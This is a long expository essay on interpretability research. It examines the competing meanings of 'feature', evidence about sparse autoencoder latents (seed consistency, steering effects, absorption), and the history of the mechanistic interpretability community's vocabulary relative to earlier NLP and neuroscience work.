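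The two parts of the test need different evidence. Automatic labels for latents rely only on the texts that activate them, so a latent could have an accurate label and no corresponding effect on the output. Steering does test the effect. Ronge and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic's researchers raised a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its highest normal activation. Asked for the best way to get to a shop down the street, the model changed its answer from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". This shows that the latent can influence the answer, but it is weaker evidence of what the latent does at normal strength. When Ronge and colleagues tried steering with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, they reproduced the basic effect but found it sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context, so the same latent could pass the test in one setup and fail it in another.

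Finally, some researchers use "feature" to mean a node in a circuit. This connects features to a task the network performs, but what counts as a feature then depends on the task and on the method for finding circuits. A latent may be a node in the circuit for one task but not in the circuit for another.

A single neuron is enough to show how far apart these eight senses are. InceptionV1's polysemantic neuron for cats and cars is a feature in some of them and not in others:

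| Sense of "feature" | What it is about | Is the cat-and-car neuron a feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar function of the input | Input | Yes |
| Property people can understand | Input | No, it responds to several |
| What a large enough network would give a neuron to | Input | Probably not, if a larger network would separate cats from cars |
| Direction | Activations | Yes, with a weight of 1 on this neuron and 0 on the rest |
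| SAE latent | Method | No, it belongs to the original network |
| Node in a circuit | Computation | Yes, if the nodes are neurons |
| Computational primitive | Computation | Nobody knows |
| Property one can manipulate to change behaviour | Activations and computation | Doubtful, because changing the neuron would affect cats and cars together |

### Two, four or twenty features

Definitions of "feature" can also conflict when everyone completely understands the network. A former interpretability researcher gives the example of a model that is shown pictures of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes and has to name the kinds of object in them. Suppose one layer represents colour and shape, and the next layer uses them to choose the word. Someone who defines features as the variables of the program would count two, colour and shape.

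One could also describe the same layer with four features, one for each kind of object. Software testers similarly sort possible inputs into groups that should behave alike, then test each group. If researchers have examined the model on only twenty pictures, they could even account for its behaviour on all of them with one feature per picture.

We can put numbers on the first two descriptions to see which one an SAE would choose. The numbers are an illustration and don't come from a real model. Let the layer have two dimensions, with blue at +1 and red at −1 on the first, and egg at +1 and cube at −1 on the second. The four kinds of object then sit at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1). The SAE's activations can't be negative, and all its directions have a length of one. (Otherwise it could lower the sparsity penalty just by making its directions longer.)

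A dictionary of properties has four directions: blue (1, 0), red (−1, 0), egg (0, 1) and cube (0, −1). It rebuilds a blue egg from two active latents:

(1, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

The usual penalty, called the L1 cost, is the sum of the activations, in this case 2. A dictionary of objects also has four directions, one pointing at each corner, and needs only one active latent:

(1, 1) = √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2)

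The object dictionary has a penalty of √2 (about 1.41), the lowest possible for any dictionary with directions of length one. Both dictionaries rebuild every object exactly, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. The penalty is lower for the object dictionary, even though we assumed that the network computes with colour and shape.

Dictionary size also matters. With ten properties that each have two values, a dictionary of properties needs 20 directions and has a sparsity penalty of 10 per object. A dictionary of objects needs 1,024 directions, but its penalty is only √10, or about 3.2. An SAE with 20 latents can't list every combination, but one with thousands can. A larger SAE might therefore find many more "features" without revealing any new variable in the network.

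The choice matters for objects missing from the SAE's training pictures. Suppose those pictures included no blue cubes, so the SAE learned directions only for the other three kinds of object. A blue cube sits at (1, −1), but the closest those directions can get with non-negative activations is (0, 0), so the SAE would represent it as nothing. The dictionary of properties would rebuild it exactly, because it learned "blue" from the blue eggs and "cube" from the red cubes. If the network uses colour and shape, it may name the blue cube correctly even though the object directions can't represent it.

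The four-feature description can still be useful. If the layer behaves differently for each kind of object but consistently within each kind, researchers can check four cases instead of every possible picture. Some knowledge may also have no more compact description. A model that knows celebrities' birthdays has probably memorised them one by one, so one feature per fact could be accurate. The right description depends on its purpose, and one researcher can report two features for this layer and another four without disagreeing about what the network does.

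### The strong feature hypothesis

In August 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used a similar example to criticise how people were thinking about SAEs. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, which gives his own views rather than his team's, he imagines a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six directions would be enough, one for each property, but a large SAE might learn nine, one for each combination. He compares this with a Borges story about a man who remembers everything but cannot think abstractly, and who gives every number its own name.

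Smith uses separate words for a direction and for what it represents, which lets him distinguish two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version, which he considers well supported, is that a network represents some or many of its features as directions. The strong version is that it represents all or nearly all of them that way. Finding more features represented as directions supports the weak version but does little to support the strong one.

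He argues that much SAE research also assumes that each direction stands for a single thing that people can understand in isolation. Combined with the strong version, this assumption implies that a long enough list of labelled directions would completely describe a model. This is the strong feature hypothesis. If it were true, researchers could in principle check that a model is safe by going through the list.

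Smith objects that it is unclear what counts as a single thing, since "dog" might be one concept or a combination of greyhounds, poodles and so on. Smith also argues that a network might need internal bookkeeping. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and nobody could work out what the counter is for from the program's inputs and outputs alone. A direction also doesn't have to mean the same thing everywhere. When Smith studied how small models handle relative clauses, some SAE latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that most strongly activated them suggested narrower roles.

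His most far-reaching objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without explicitly representing it. A chess player could move knights correctly by looking up a stored rule, or through habits that together amount to following the rule. AlphaZero, a chess program, may prefer one move to another because of a deep search through possible continuations, and there may be no single place in the system that contains the reason for that preference.

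This affects estimates of how many features remain to be found. Olah noted in the same 2024 update that an SAE with 13 million latents included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also has knowledge of individual coffee shops there. He inferred that there were probably at least a hundred times as many features still to find. Smith accepts this kind of reasoning only if a model must have a direction for every piece of its knowledge. If some of that knowledge is tacit, a dictionary could keep growing without including it.

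The AlphaZero example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit remains open. AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that programmers wrote, and Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights.

One reader commented on Smith's post that existing methods couldn't distinguish a network in which the strong version is false from one in which it is true but people can't understand the features. Smith replied that a structure would count against the strong version if it had a clear function but didn't fit the model of separate directions, and he cited the evidence for multidimensional features. When another reader asked for a more specific definition of "feature", he said he meant a direction with a specific function in the model. He added that people often rescued the hypothesis by making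 "feature" vaguer.

Another reader gave a theoretical argument for directions. If a network has to make a yes-or-no decision about a property, the direction at right angles to the boundary between the two answers is a natural way to represent that property. Smith thought the question was ultimately empirical, and that the best reason to believe in linear representations was that researchers had found many examples that held up well.

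It's also unclear whether anyone believed the strong hypothesis. Smith concedes that many researchers probably held more careful views, but argues that some of their plans and methods assumed something like it. He doesn't think the hypothesis has to be true for SAEs to be useful. He reads a July 2024 image by Olah and colleagues as a plain statement of the hypothesis. But that same month, Olah wrote that features might be multidimensional and that definitions should change as research advances. This makes it hard to attribute the strictest version to him, though it doesn't rebut Smith's point about methods.

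In a later review of his own post, Smith said that the title should have used "is wrong" instead of "could be wrong". He now gave most weight to a regress argument. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. This is a strong objection to treating a labelled direction as a full explanation. It is weaker against someone who thinks that a direction gets its meaning from how later layers use it, and Smith himself finds a version without the claim about human meanings easier to defend. He also thinks that the field has moved away from the strong hypothesis and that SAEs remain useful for exploring a model, and neither claim depends on the regress argument being right.

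### The word in 2026

Researchers had not agreed on a definition of "feature" by 2026. Joshi and colleagues use the word for a subspace, Ronge and colleagues for an SAE latent, and Grindrod for an interpretable pattern of activation. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. This definition is stricter than the other three because a structure must pass both tests. But researchers need a concept in mind before they can run the tests, so the AlphaFold problem applies here too.

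Anthropic did more than any other laboratory to popularise the word "feature", but now sometimes does without it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, its July 2026 paper, introduces its method mainly in terms of "representations" and "J-lens vectors", and mentions features only in passing. A J-lens vector is a direction that corresponds to one token in the model's vocabulary. To find it, the researchers measure how small changes at a given layer affect the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later in the text, and average the results over a thousand prompts. Anyone with access to the model could repeat this calculation without having to define "feature".

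This precision limits what the method can find, because many concepts don't correspond to a single token. The problem of the eggs and cubes also remains, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the layer has dimensions, so the same activation can be built from J-lens vectors in many ways. The researchers narrow the choice by allowing only combinations of a few vectors with non-negative weights, and they call the exact limit on the number of vectors somewhat arbitrary.

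## Which disagreements about features are about words, and which are about networks?

Because "feature" is used in so many senses, two researchers can contradict each other without disagreeing about any network. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a test for such cases in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). Roughly, he counts a dispute as verbal if it arises entirely because the parties disagree about what a word means. His test is to ban the word and its synonyms, then ask the parties what they still disagree about. If they can name something, the dispute was at least partly about the world; otherwise, it was probably verbal.

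Chalmers takes an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel circles the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. People can disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. Once everyone agrees on that, they have nothing left to argue about. By contrast, two people who stop using the term "free will" may still disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible in a deterministic world.

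In a variant that Chalmers calls the *subscript gambit*, people replace the contested word with two new ones, such as feature₁ and feature₂, and stipulate a meaning for each. The test has limits. Two people may disagree only verbally about a sentence that another two disagree about substantively. A few words may also express concepts too basic to replace, but "feature" is probably not one of them, since researchers can talk about neurons, directions and latents instead. Chalmers also describes verbal *agreement*, in which people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently.

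### Do sparse autoencoders find the model's own units?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would list the features a model really uses, while others regard its latents as one useful description among many. If there is one correct list and SAEs find it, then SAEs trained from different random starting weights, which are set by a number called the *seed*, should learn mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

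They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The order of the latents within an SAE is arbitrary, so an algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, making the average cosine similarity as high as possible. It did this once for the directions that determine when latents activate and once for the directions they contribute to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose called a latent "shared" if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times. (Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so the pairs had to be much closer than chance.)

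By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague description. A group that trains a single SAE will miss some interpretable latents that another run would have found.

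Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that better training can make SAEs more consistent, and that researchers should routinely report this consistency. One reason they give is that researchers could reuse the labels of consistent latents instead of labelling latents again for every new SAE. They achieved an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents with Top-k SAEs for Pythia 160M.

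That figure is an average, so it isn't comparable with the 42%, which is the share of latents that pass a threshold of 0.7. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, in which case all the latents pass, or that 60% of pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the rest have 0.575, in which case only 60% pass. Song and colleagues also tried various settings for each type of SAE and kept those that gave the most consistent latents over three runs. Their result therefore shows how consistent SAEs can be, and is weaker evidence about the SAEs that people already use.

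The two groups do disagree about how stable Top-k SAEs are, and no definition will settle that. Paulo and Belrose found them less stable than SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation, while Song and colleagues found them among the most stable. Song and colleagues used half as many latents, a different part of the model and 500 million tokens instead of 8 billion. These differences could well matter, since Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with more latents overlap less and that longer training increases the overlap. A controlled comparison could show which group is right.

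Even perfect consistency would not prove that an SAE had found the model's units. In the example of the eggs and cubes, SAEs with different seeds could agree every time on one direction for each kind of object, although we assumed that the network computed with colour and shape. Inconsistency doesn't prove failure either. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data made from 80 known features. The latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched those from other runs with a similarity of only 0.77. Because there were twice as many latents as features, several latents could match the same feature, and different runs learned different latents.

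Song and colleagues also use a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. Suppose each activation is a combination of at most *k* directions, and no two different combinations of that size produce the same activation. Given enough varied data, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and rebuild the data exactly must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their directions. In their small artificial test, where the SAE had as many latents as there were features, Top-k SAEs recovered the true directions with a similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. SAEs for language models do not rebuild activations exactly, and nobody knows the right number of latents, so the theorem is encouraging but does not guarantee that their dictionaries are unique.

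In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) made the question more precise by defining a set of units as *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). To test completeness, they moved latents from larger SAEs for GPT-2 small into smaller ones. An improved reconstruction means the latent has added something new, whereas a latent that repeats information the smaller SAE already has makes the reconstruction worse, because that information is included twice. One latent for the phrase "make sure", from an SAE with 1,536 latents, had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. When that latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.589 higher than at other times, compared with a rise of 0.293 for the larger SAE.

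Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each of the original 49,152 directions from about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. This is good evidence that many latents have meaningful parts. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, and the experiment can't show whether GPT-2 ever uses the parts separately.

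If we ban the word "feature", the dispute turns into at least four questions:

- Will another training run produce the same directions?
- Does a larger SAE add information that a smaller one lacks?
- Can the directions be split into simpler ones?
- Do later layers of the model compute with these directions?

Researchers have measured answers to the first three questions, and the results are evidence against a canonical dictionary, at least for the SAEs tested. The fourth question needs other experiments. Whether to say that "SAEs find features" is a disagreement about words, since some people use "feature" for an SAE's latents and others use it for the model's own units. Some of the remaining disagreement is about goals. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a pragmatically useful description, and Song and colleagues reply that such a description is more useful if it is stable.

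It's hard to blame the word "feature" for any delay here. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training runs as robust to the seed, based on two seeds. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier reports that SAEs for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents, and point out that those SAEs were smaller and of a different type. The problem was probably harder to see in those SAEs. The strong sense of "feature" may even have helped, because researchers who hoped to list all of a model's features assumed there was a unique list, and Paulo and Belrose could test that assumption.

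### How many features are in a circle?

Latents that vary between seeds may still reflect something stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another run. Latents that reappeared carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. Unstable ones had little effect individually and tended to respond to rare details of spelling or form. In a model with artificial data, though, different runs recovered the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them into latents differently.

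For example, suppose a model stores some property as a position on a circle, and an SAE has three latents for that plane. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, the SAE can rebuild every point from non-negative amounts of two neighbouring latents. A second run might learn three directions rotated by 60 degrees from the first. Each latent would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its closest counterparts, so the two SAEs would share no latents by Paulo and Belrose's threshold, even though both rebuild the circle perfectly.

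Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind for the days of the week and the months of the year. In GPT-2, according to Leask and colleagues, a cluster of SAE latents forms a cycle when it reconstructs the activations for weekday names. Engels and colleagues first published their work as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* and later changed "Linear" to "One-Dimensionally Linear". The new title reflects a distinction Olah also drew between being one-dimensional and being linear.

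One reply is that several ordinary directions can describe a circle just as well, for example one for each day of the week. This reply is at least partly right. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the days are evenly spaced, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). These positions stay the same whether we count one feature, two or seven, so people who disagree only about the count disagree only about words.

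If researchers stopped using the word "feature", they would still disagree about two things in how a model represents the days of the week. The first is why the days sit on a circle in calendar order. Seven unrelated directions could be in any order, so a list of seven latents leaves that order out. The second is whether the model uses a day's full position on the circle, which takes both coordinates because the first alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. The model could add two days by rotating a point by about 103 degrees, or it could look up each answer separately without using the circle. Engels and colleagues studied questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They reported that intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B affected the answers, which is evidence about the networks however we define a feature.

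The circle also complicates the usual account of superposition, in which overlap between directions is a cost. Monday and Tuesday have a similarity of 0.62, which is a large overlap. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap matters only to the extent that a model's inputs activate both directions together. For two latents *i* and *j*, they define

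effective interference = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × average of (zᵢ × zⱼ)

where each *d* is a latent's direction and each *z* is its activation on a given input. If no token activates both Monday and Tuesday, the average is zero and so is the interference, however much the directions overlap. Overlap can then record that two days are close in the week at no cost to the reconstruction.

Costa and Tolooshams use "directions", "features" and "concepts" interchangeably. This does no harm in their paper, because they can measure every term in the formula. But when "feature" means the same as "direction", nobody can ask whether a feature has more than one dimension. The wording of *Toy Models of Superposition* had created a similar obstacle, as Olah acknowledged. However, researchers could tell from the linear representation hypothesis what a counterexample would look like, and Engels and colleagues found theirs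 with SAEs, a tool built on the assumption that features are directions. In this case the vocabulary probably helped the experiment more than it delayed it.

### Does a readable latent show that the model learned something?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues found similar scores for trained and untrained models, which casts doubt on treating a latent's clear label as evidence that the model has learned the labelled concept. The scores could be similar because an untrained transformer still gives each token its own random list of numbers, and some trace of that list may survive in later layers. An SAE could then find a direction that responds to the word "the", and a labelling system would describe it correctly, but the label would reveal nothing about training.

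Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. According to the summary by Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, SAEs with encoders or decoders frozen at random values did about as well as fully trained ones at editing a model's behaviour and at detecting known properties from a few latents. This challenge differs from the one Heap and colleagues raised. If a partly random SAE scores well, a good score does not show that an SAE needed to learn its directions.

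The phrase "interpretable feature" conflates three claims: that a person can predict from the label which texts will activate the latent, that training the model produced the pattern the latent responds to, and that training the SAE was necessary to find that pattern. Nobody in this dispute needs to deny the first claim, and a researcher who means only that can accept the results of both control experiments. A good label doesn't establish the other two claims, which are about the model and the SAE.

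Lamsiyah and colleagues give the most careful response to both experiments. They treat the similar scores as a limitation of the scoring method, which leaves open how much the internals of trained and untrained models differ. They recommend testing labels with harder cases, such as near misses that shouldn't activate the latent, and checking whether the same description fits unrelated latents equally well. They also warn that a latent's reappearance across runs doesn't validate its meaning. For example, an SAE for an untrained transformer might find a latent for "the" in every run.

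A better response to Heap and colleagues is to test latents on a task that an untrained model can't do. In Hoang and colleagues' task, a prompt pairs sets of words with labels, for example "produce" and "smell" with "find". Later the model sees one of these sets mixed with irrelevant words and must give its label. They chose nine latents from a 65,536-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B that were active on at least 90% of the examples and passed further checks for consistency across prompts. Removing all nine reduced accuracy on questions the model had previously answered correctly to 18.4%, compared with an average of 93.6% when they removed nine other latents with similar activity.

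An untrained model would have failed the task from the start, so the nine latents must carry something that depends on training. However, the experiment doesn't answer Korznikov and colleagues, because the comparison latents came from the same trained SAE. Answering them would require a comparison with latents from a partly random SAE.

The word "feature" is more likely to have caused a delay in this dispute than in the other three. If a feature is by definition a property that the network represents, finding an "interpretable feature" already seems to show that the network represents something, and testing an untrained network as a control seems unnecessary. Calling it "a latent whose activity we can predict from a label" would not imply this. The evidence is only circumstantial, since researchers may skip controls for many other reasons.

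### Does a latent do what it detects?

Labels describe what activates a latent, and steering tests its effect. If steering works as expected on a few prompts, it is tempting to assume that the latent pushes the model's output the same way everywhere. Hoang and colleagues tested this assumption in July 2026, in the same model. Their method is simple in outline:

1. Find contexts in which a latent is active.
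2. In each context, rebuild the model's activations from the SAE with that latent and without it.
3. Run the rest of the model on both versions, and record how removing the latent changes the score of every possible next token.
4. Compare the changes across contexts.

The changes in scores for each context form a vector. Hoang and colleagues measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of contexts. If removing a latent always lowers the score of "France" and does little else, the average is close to 1. If removing it mainly lowers the score of "apple" in one context and "car" in another, the similarity for that pair is close to 0.

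They expected the most consistency from latents tied to stable facts. To find some, they used a benchmark in which researchers try to change the country that a model associates with a city without changing the city's other attributes. They then set aside latents with fewer than eight usable contexts. Very few of the rest had one consistent effect:

| Type of SAE | Latents with enough contexts | One consistent direction | Effects within a few dimensions | Other patterns, or none identified |
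|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,632 |
| Top-k | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 729 |
| Matryoshka Batch Top-k | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,214 |

Even for Top-k, the best of the three, only 1.2% of the latents had a single consistent effect. Hoang and colleagues also examined 239 latents that were regularly active in tasks such as copying, applying a rule from the prompt or translating a word. They could classify the effects of only 80, of which 74 had diffuse effects and three had one consistent direction.

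Removing a latent always changes the SAE's reconstruction in the same direction, so the variation in its effect on the scores must come from the later layers, which combine the change with everything else in the context. We should expect this variation for some latents. A latent that helps the model copy a word has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next, so it may serve the same function each time without ever having the same effect on the scores. An inconsistent direction of effect is therefore poor evidence that a latent has no function, though it makes the latent hard to use for steering.

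The exact counts may not generalise. The study covers one layer of one model and at most 64 contexts per latent, and "none identified" may only mean that the evidence was unclear. The selection method also picked 12,900 latents from the ReLU SAE for the city-and-country task, about a fifth of the dictionary. It seems unlikely that so many are mainly about countries, so some of the inconsistent effects may come from latents only loosely related to the task. Even so, consistent effects are so rare in all three SAEs that the main finding probably doesn't depend on these details.

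An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues, which can be illustrated with two coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for positive film reviews and −1 for negative ones, but has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, but changing it would affect later layers. A researcher chooses the direction halfway between the two coordinate axes, which correlates with sentiment, and replaces a positive review's component along it with that of a negative review. This moves the positive review from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The nonzero second coordinate then changes the output through a route that is inactive without the intervention.

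Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model doesn't use a latent when it does, because a backup like those in the indirect-object circuit can hide the effect of removing the latent.

A latent can also fail to activate on inputs that fit its label. Chanin and colleagues call one such failure *feature absorption*. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words that start with "L", alongside a more specific latent for "lion". The general latent should also activate on "lion", but it may not. The SAE's sparsity penalty favors this outcome because, as with the eggs and cubes, using one latent for a combination incurs a smaller penalty than using two separate ones. The "lion" latent may therefore shift to include the first letter.

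The texts that activate the general latent all contain words starting with "L", so the label looks perfect. But removing the latent wouldn't remove the first letter of "lion" from the model's activations. Whether to call it "the starts-with-L feature, with exceptions" or something else is a question about words, but a linear probe trained directly on the activations can help answer the empirical question of whether the first letter of "lion" is still there. Paulo and Belrose doubted that absorption was the main reason latents vary between seeds, because longer training increases absorption and yet made their SAEs more alike.

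Some researchers have already applied something like the subscript gambit. Hoang and colleagues report that Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguish "input features", which mainly capture patterns in the text, from "output features", whose effect on the model's output makes sense to people. Researchers can then ask how often a latent is both. Without this distinction, a researcher who labels latents and a researcher who steers with them could agree that a latent is "the France feature", even if the first means that it responds to France and the second means that it makes the model talk about France.

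Chalmers would call this a verbal agreement. It is harder to notice than a verbal dispute, because people who seem to agree have no reason to ask what each other means. It may have made the assumption of a consistent effect seem safer than it was. Hoang and colleagues explicitly treat "latent" and "feature" as synonyms, but they still measured detection and effect separately. They also tested three kinds of SAE without having to train any, because another group had published them.

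## Did the new vocabulary cut its users off from earlier research?

The new vocabulary was partly responsible, but another reason was that the researchers who adopted "feature", "circuit" and "superposition" published in different places from those who had studied language models before them. For some years, many in each group knew little of the other's work. Several of the newer group's tools have close predecessors in neuroscience, mathematics and language research. The clearest example of overlooked work is a popular guide that credited a central technique to a 2022 paper, although other researchers had applied it to neural networks two years earlier.

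### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, approach the split through the field's own name. They found that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways, two of them technical and two cultural:

1. Research that explains a network's behaviour through causal mechanisms, the steps by which some internal quantities produce others.
2. Research that describes anything inside a network, with or without a claim about causes.
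3. Research by members of the community that calls itself mechanistic.
4. All research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

Four imaginary papers show how far these come apart:

| Paper | Causal mechanisms | Any internals | The community | All interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language researchers change a neuron and measure the effect on the output | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
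| Language researchers show that a layer contains information about grammar | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A member of the mechanistic community lists labelled SAE latents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language researchers test a model's answers without looking inside | No | No | No | Yes |

Under the community meaning, the list of latents is mechanistic and the experiment on the neuron is not, which is the opposite of how the causal meaning classifies them. A reader would have to know who wrote a paper to classify it this way. In his widely read 2022 guide, Neel Nanda avoided a strict technical definition and said the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique.

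### Two communities, one kind of model

By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of the linguistic structure inside neural networks. Their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, took place in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any Association for Computational Linguistics conference. The association added a main track for interpretability in 2020. These researchers studied attention patterns, individual neurons and the geometry of word vectors.

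Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image networks. Most interpretability research on those networks used *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction. Olah has confirmed that he wanted the term to distinguish circuits from saliency maps. The approach was new in computer vision, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, others were already pursuing similar goals in language models when the Circuits researchers turned to them in 2021.

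Many people who adopted the new vocabulary came to interpretability from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers therefore never saw the work. Beginners in the newer group could also easily miss earlier NLP research, since popular guides often began their coverage of language-model research in 2021 or 2022.

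### Complaints, but no count

When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of relevant work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Others said particular results were not new.

Saphra and Wiegreffe rely partly on these posts as evidence of reinvention. The posts show that several established researchers felt ignored, and some point to specific omissions, but they can't show how common the omissions were. Saphra and Wiegreffe had also both published in the older tradition, so they know its literature well but are not neutral observers. A proper count would take a sample of papers from the newer community, list the relevant precedents for each, and check how many of those each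 paper cites. It would also need a comparison with other fast-growing fields, where people surely miss earlier work too.

Not all of the complaints are about the three words. Belinkov criticised a paper about interpreting and controlling language models through their representations, and he could have made the same complaint whatever the paper called those representations.

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, blamed the vocabulary more directly in 2023. He argued that AI safety researchers' work on polysemanticity and superposition had "created generational confusion and insularity" because it proceeded separately from existing research on *entanglement*, the mixing of several factors in one unit. He said the difference in terminology had confused and limited him personally. His main complaint was that *Zoom In* and an earlier article had started a line of research that led others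 into redundant work, not that citations were missing.

His own experience is direct evidence that the new vocabulary hindered at least one person. Redundancy is harder to establish, since two groups can study the same topic for years without doing the same experiment. Whether the newer work is redundant depends on how much each new idea shares with the older one.

### Superposition and its predecessors

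Researchers were already using the word "superposition" before 2020. Elhage and colleagues trace it to Arora and colleagues, who had suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings may be a superposition of vectors, one for each meaning. Elhage and colleagues' "Toy Models of Superposition" says in its introduction that "Feature superposition isn't a novel idea" and discusses predecessors at length.

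A *distributed representation*, which Geoffrey Hinton and others described in 1986, represents a concept by a pattern across many units instead of by a single unit. Elhage and colleagues found that people use the phrase for two different things. Suppose a network must represent 16 objects, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A *local code* would use 16 neurons, one per object. A network could instead use four neurons for shape and four for colour, or number the objects in binary with four neurons, since four on-or-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns.

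Both alternatives are more distributed than the local code, but only the binary code has fewer neurons than properties, using four neurons for four shapes and four colours. It also breaks down when two objects appear together, because if the neurons for both switch on, the patterns 0011 and 0101 combine into 0111, which stands for a third object. The toy models were built to study this interference, and Elhage and colleagues noticed that the neuroscientists they had read paid much less attention to how often features occur together.

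A representation can also be fully distributed without superposition. If a layer of two neurons represents "blue" along (0.71, 0.71) and "egg" along (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both properties, but the directions are orthogonal. The term "superposition" therefore makes a distinction that "distributed representation" leaves unclear.

The other main predecessor is *compressed sensing*, a branch of mathematics that asks how few measurements one needs to recover a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. For a list of *n* numbers of which at most *k* are not zero, the number of measurements *m* must be at least

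m ≥ C · k · log(n/k)

where *C* is a constant. The toy model faces a similar problem with a cruder method of recovery, so Elhage and colleagues could use this theorem to limit how much superposition is possible. If each feature is present in a share *p* of inputs, *k* is about *pn*, and the inequality becomes

n/m ≤ 1 / (C · p · log(1/p))

If we ignore the constant and use natural logarithms, the limit is about 4 features per dimension when *p* is 0.1 and about 22 when *p* is 0.01. So at a fixed sparsity, the number of recoverable features grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially. Researchers in the older field had already done the hard part of this argument, and the new word did not stop anyone from using their work.

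### Sparse coding and disentanglement

The sparse autoencoder has an equally clear ancestry. *Sparse coding*, which goes back at least to work by Olshausen and Field in 1996, starts with a table of data *H* and looks for two others whose product approximates it:

H ≈ AB

Each row of *B* is a direction, and *A* records how much of each direction is present in each example, with most entries at zero. Neuroscientists call this *sparse coding* and computer scientists call it *dictionary learning*. Neuroscientists usually treat brain cells as the sparse code for an image. Interpretability researchers instead treat a network's neurons as the dense data and look for a sparse code behind them.

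Elhage and colleagues described the search for directions in superposition as a fairly standard sparse coding problem, and Bricken and colleagues put "dictionary learning" in the subtitle of their 2023 paper. Both groups used established terms for the method rather than presenting it as new. They contributed by applying it to transformers and testing what the resulting directions do. Sparse codes for language also had precedents, since NLP researchers were making sparse, interpretable versions of word vectors by 2018.

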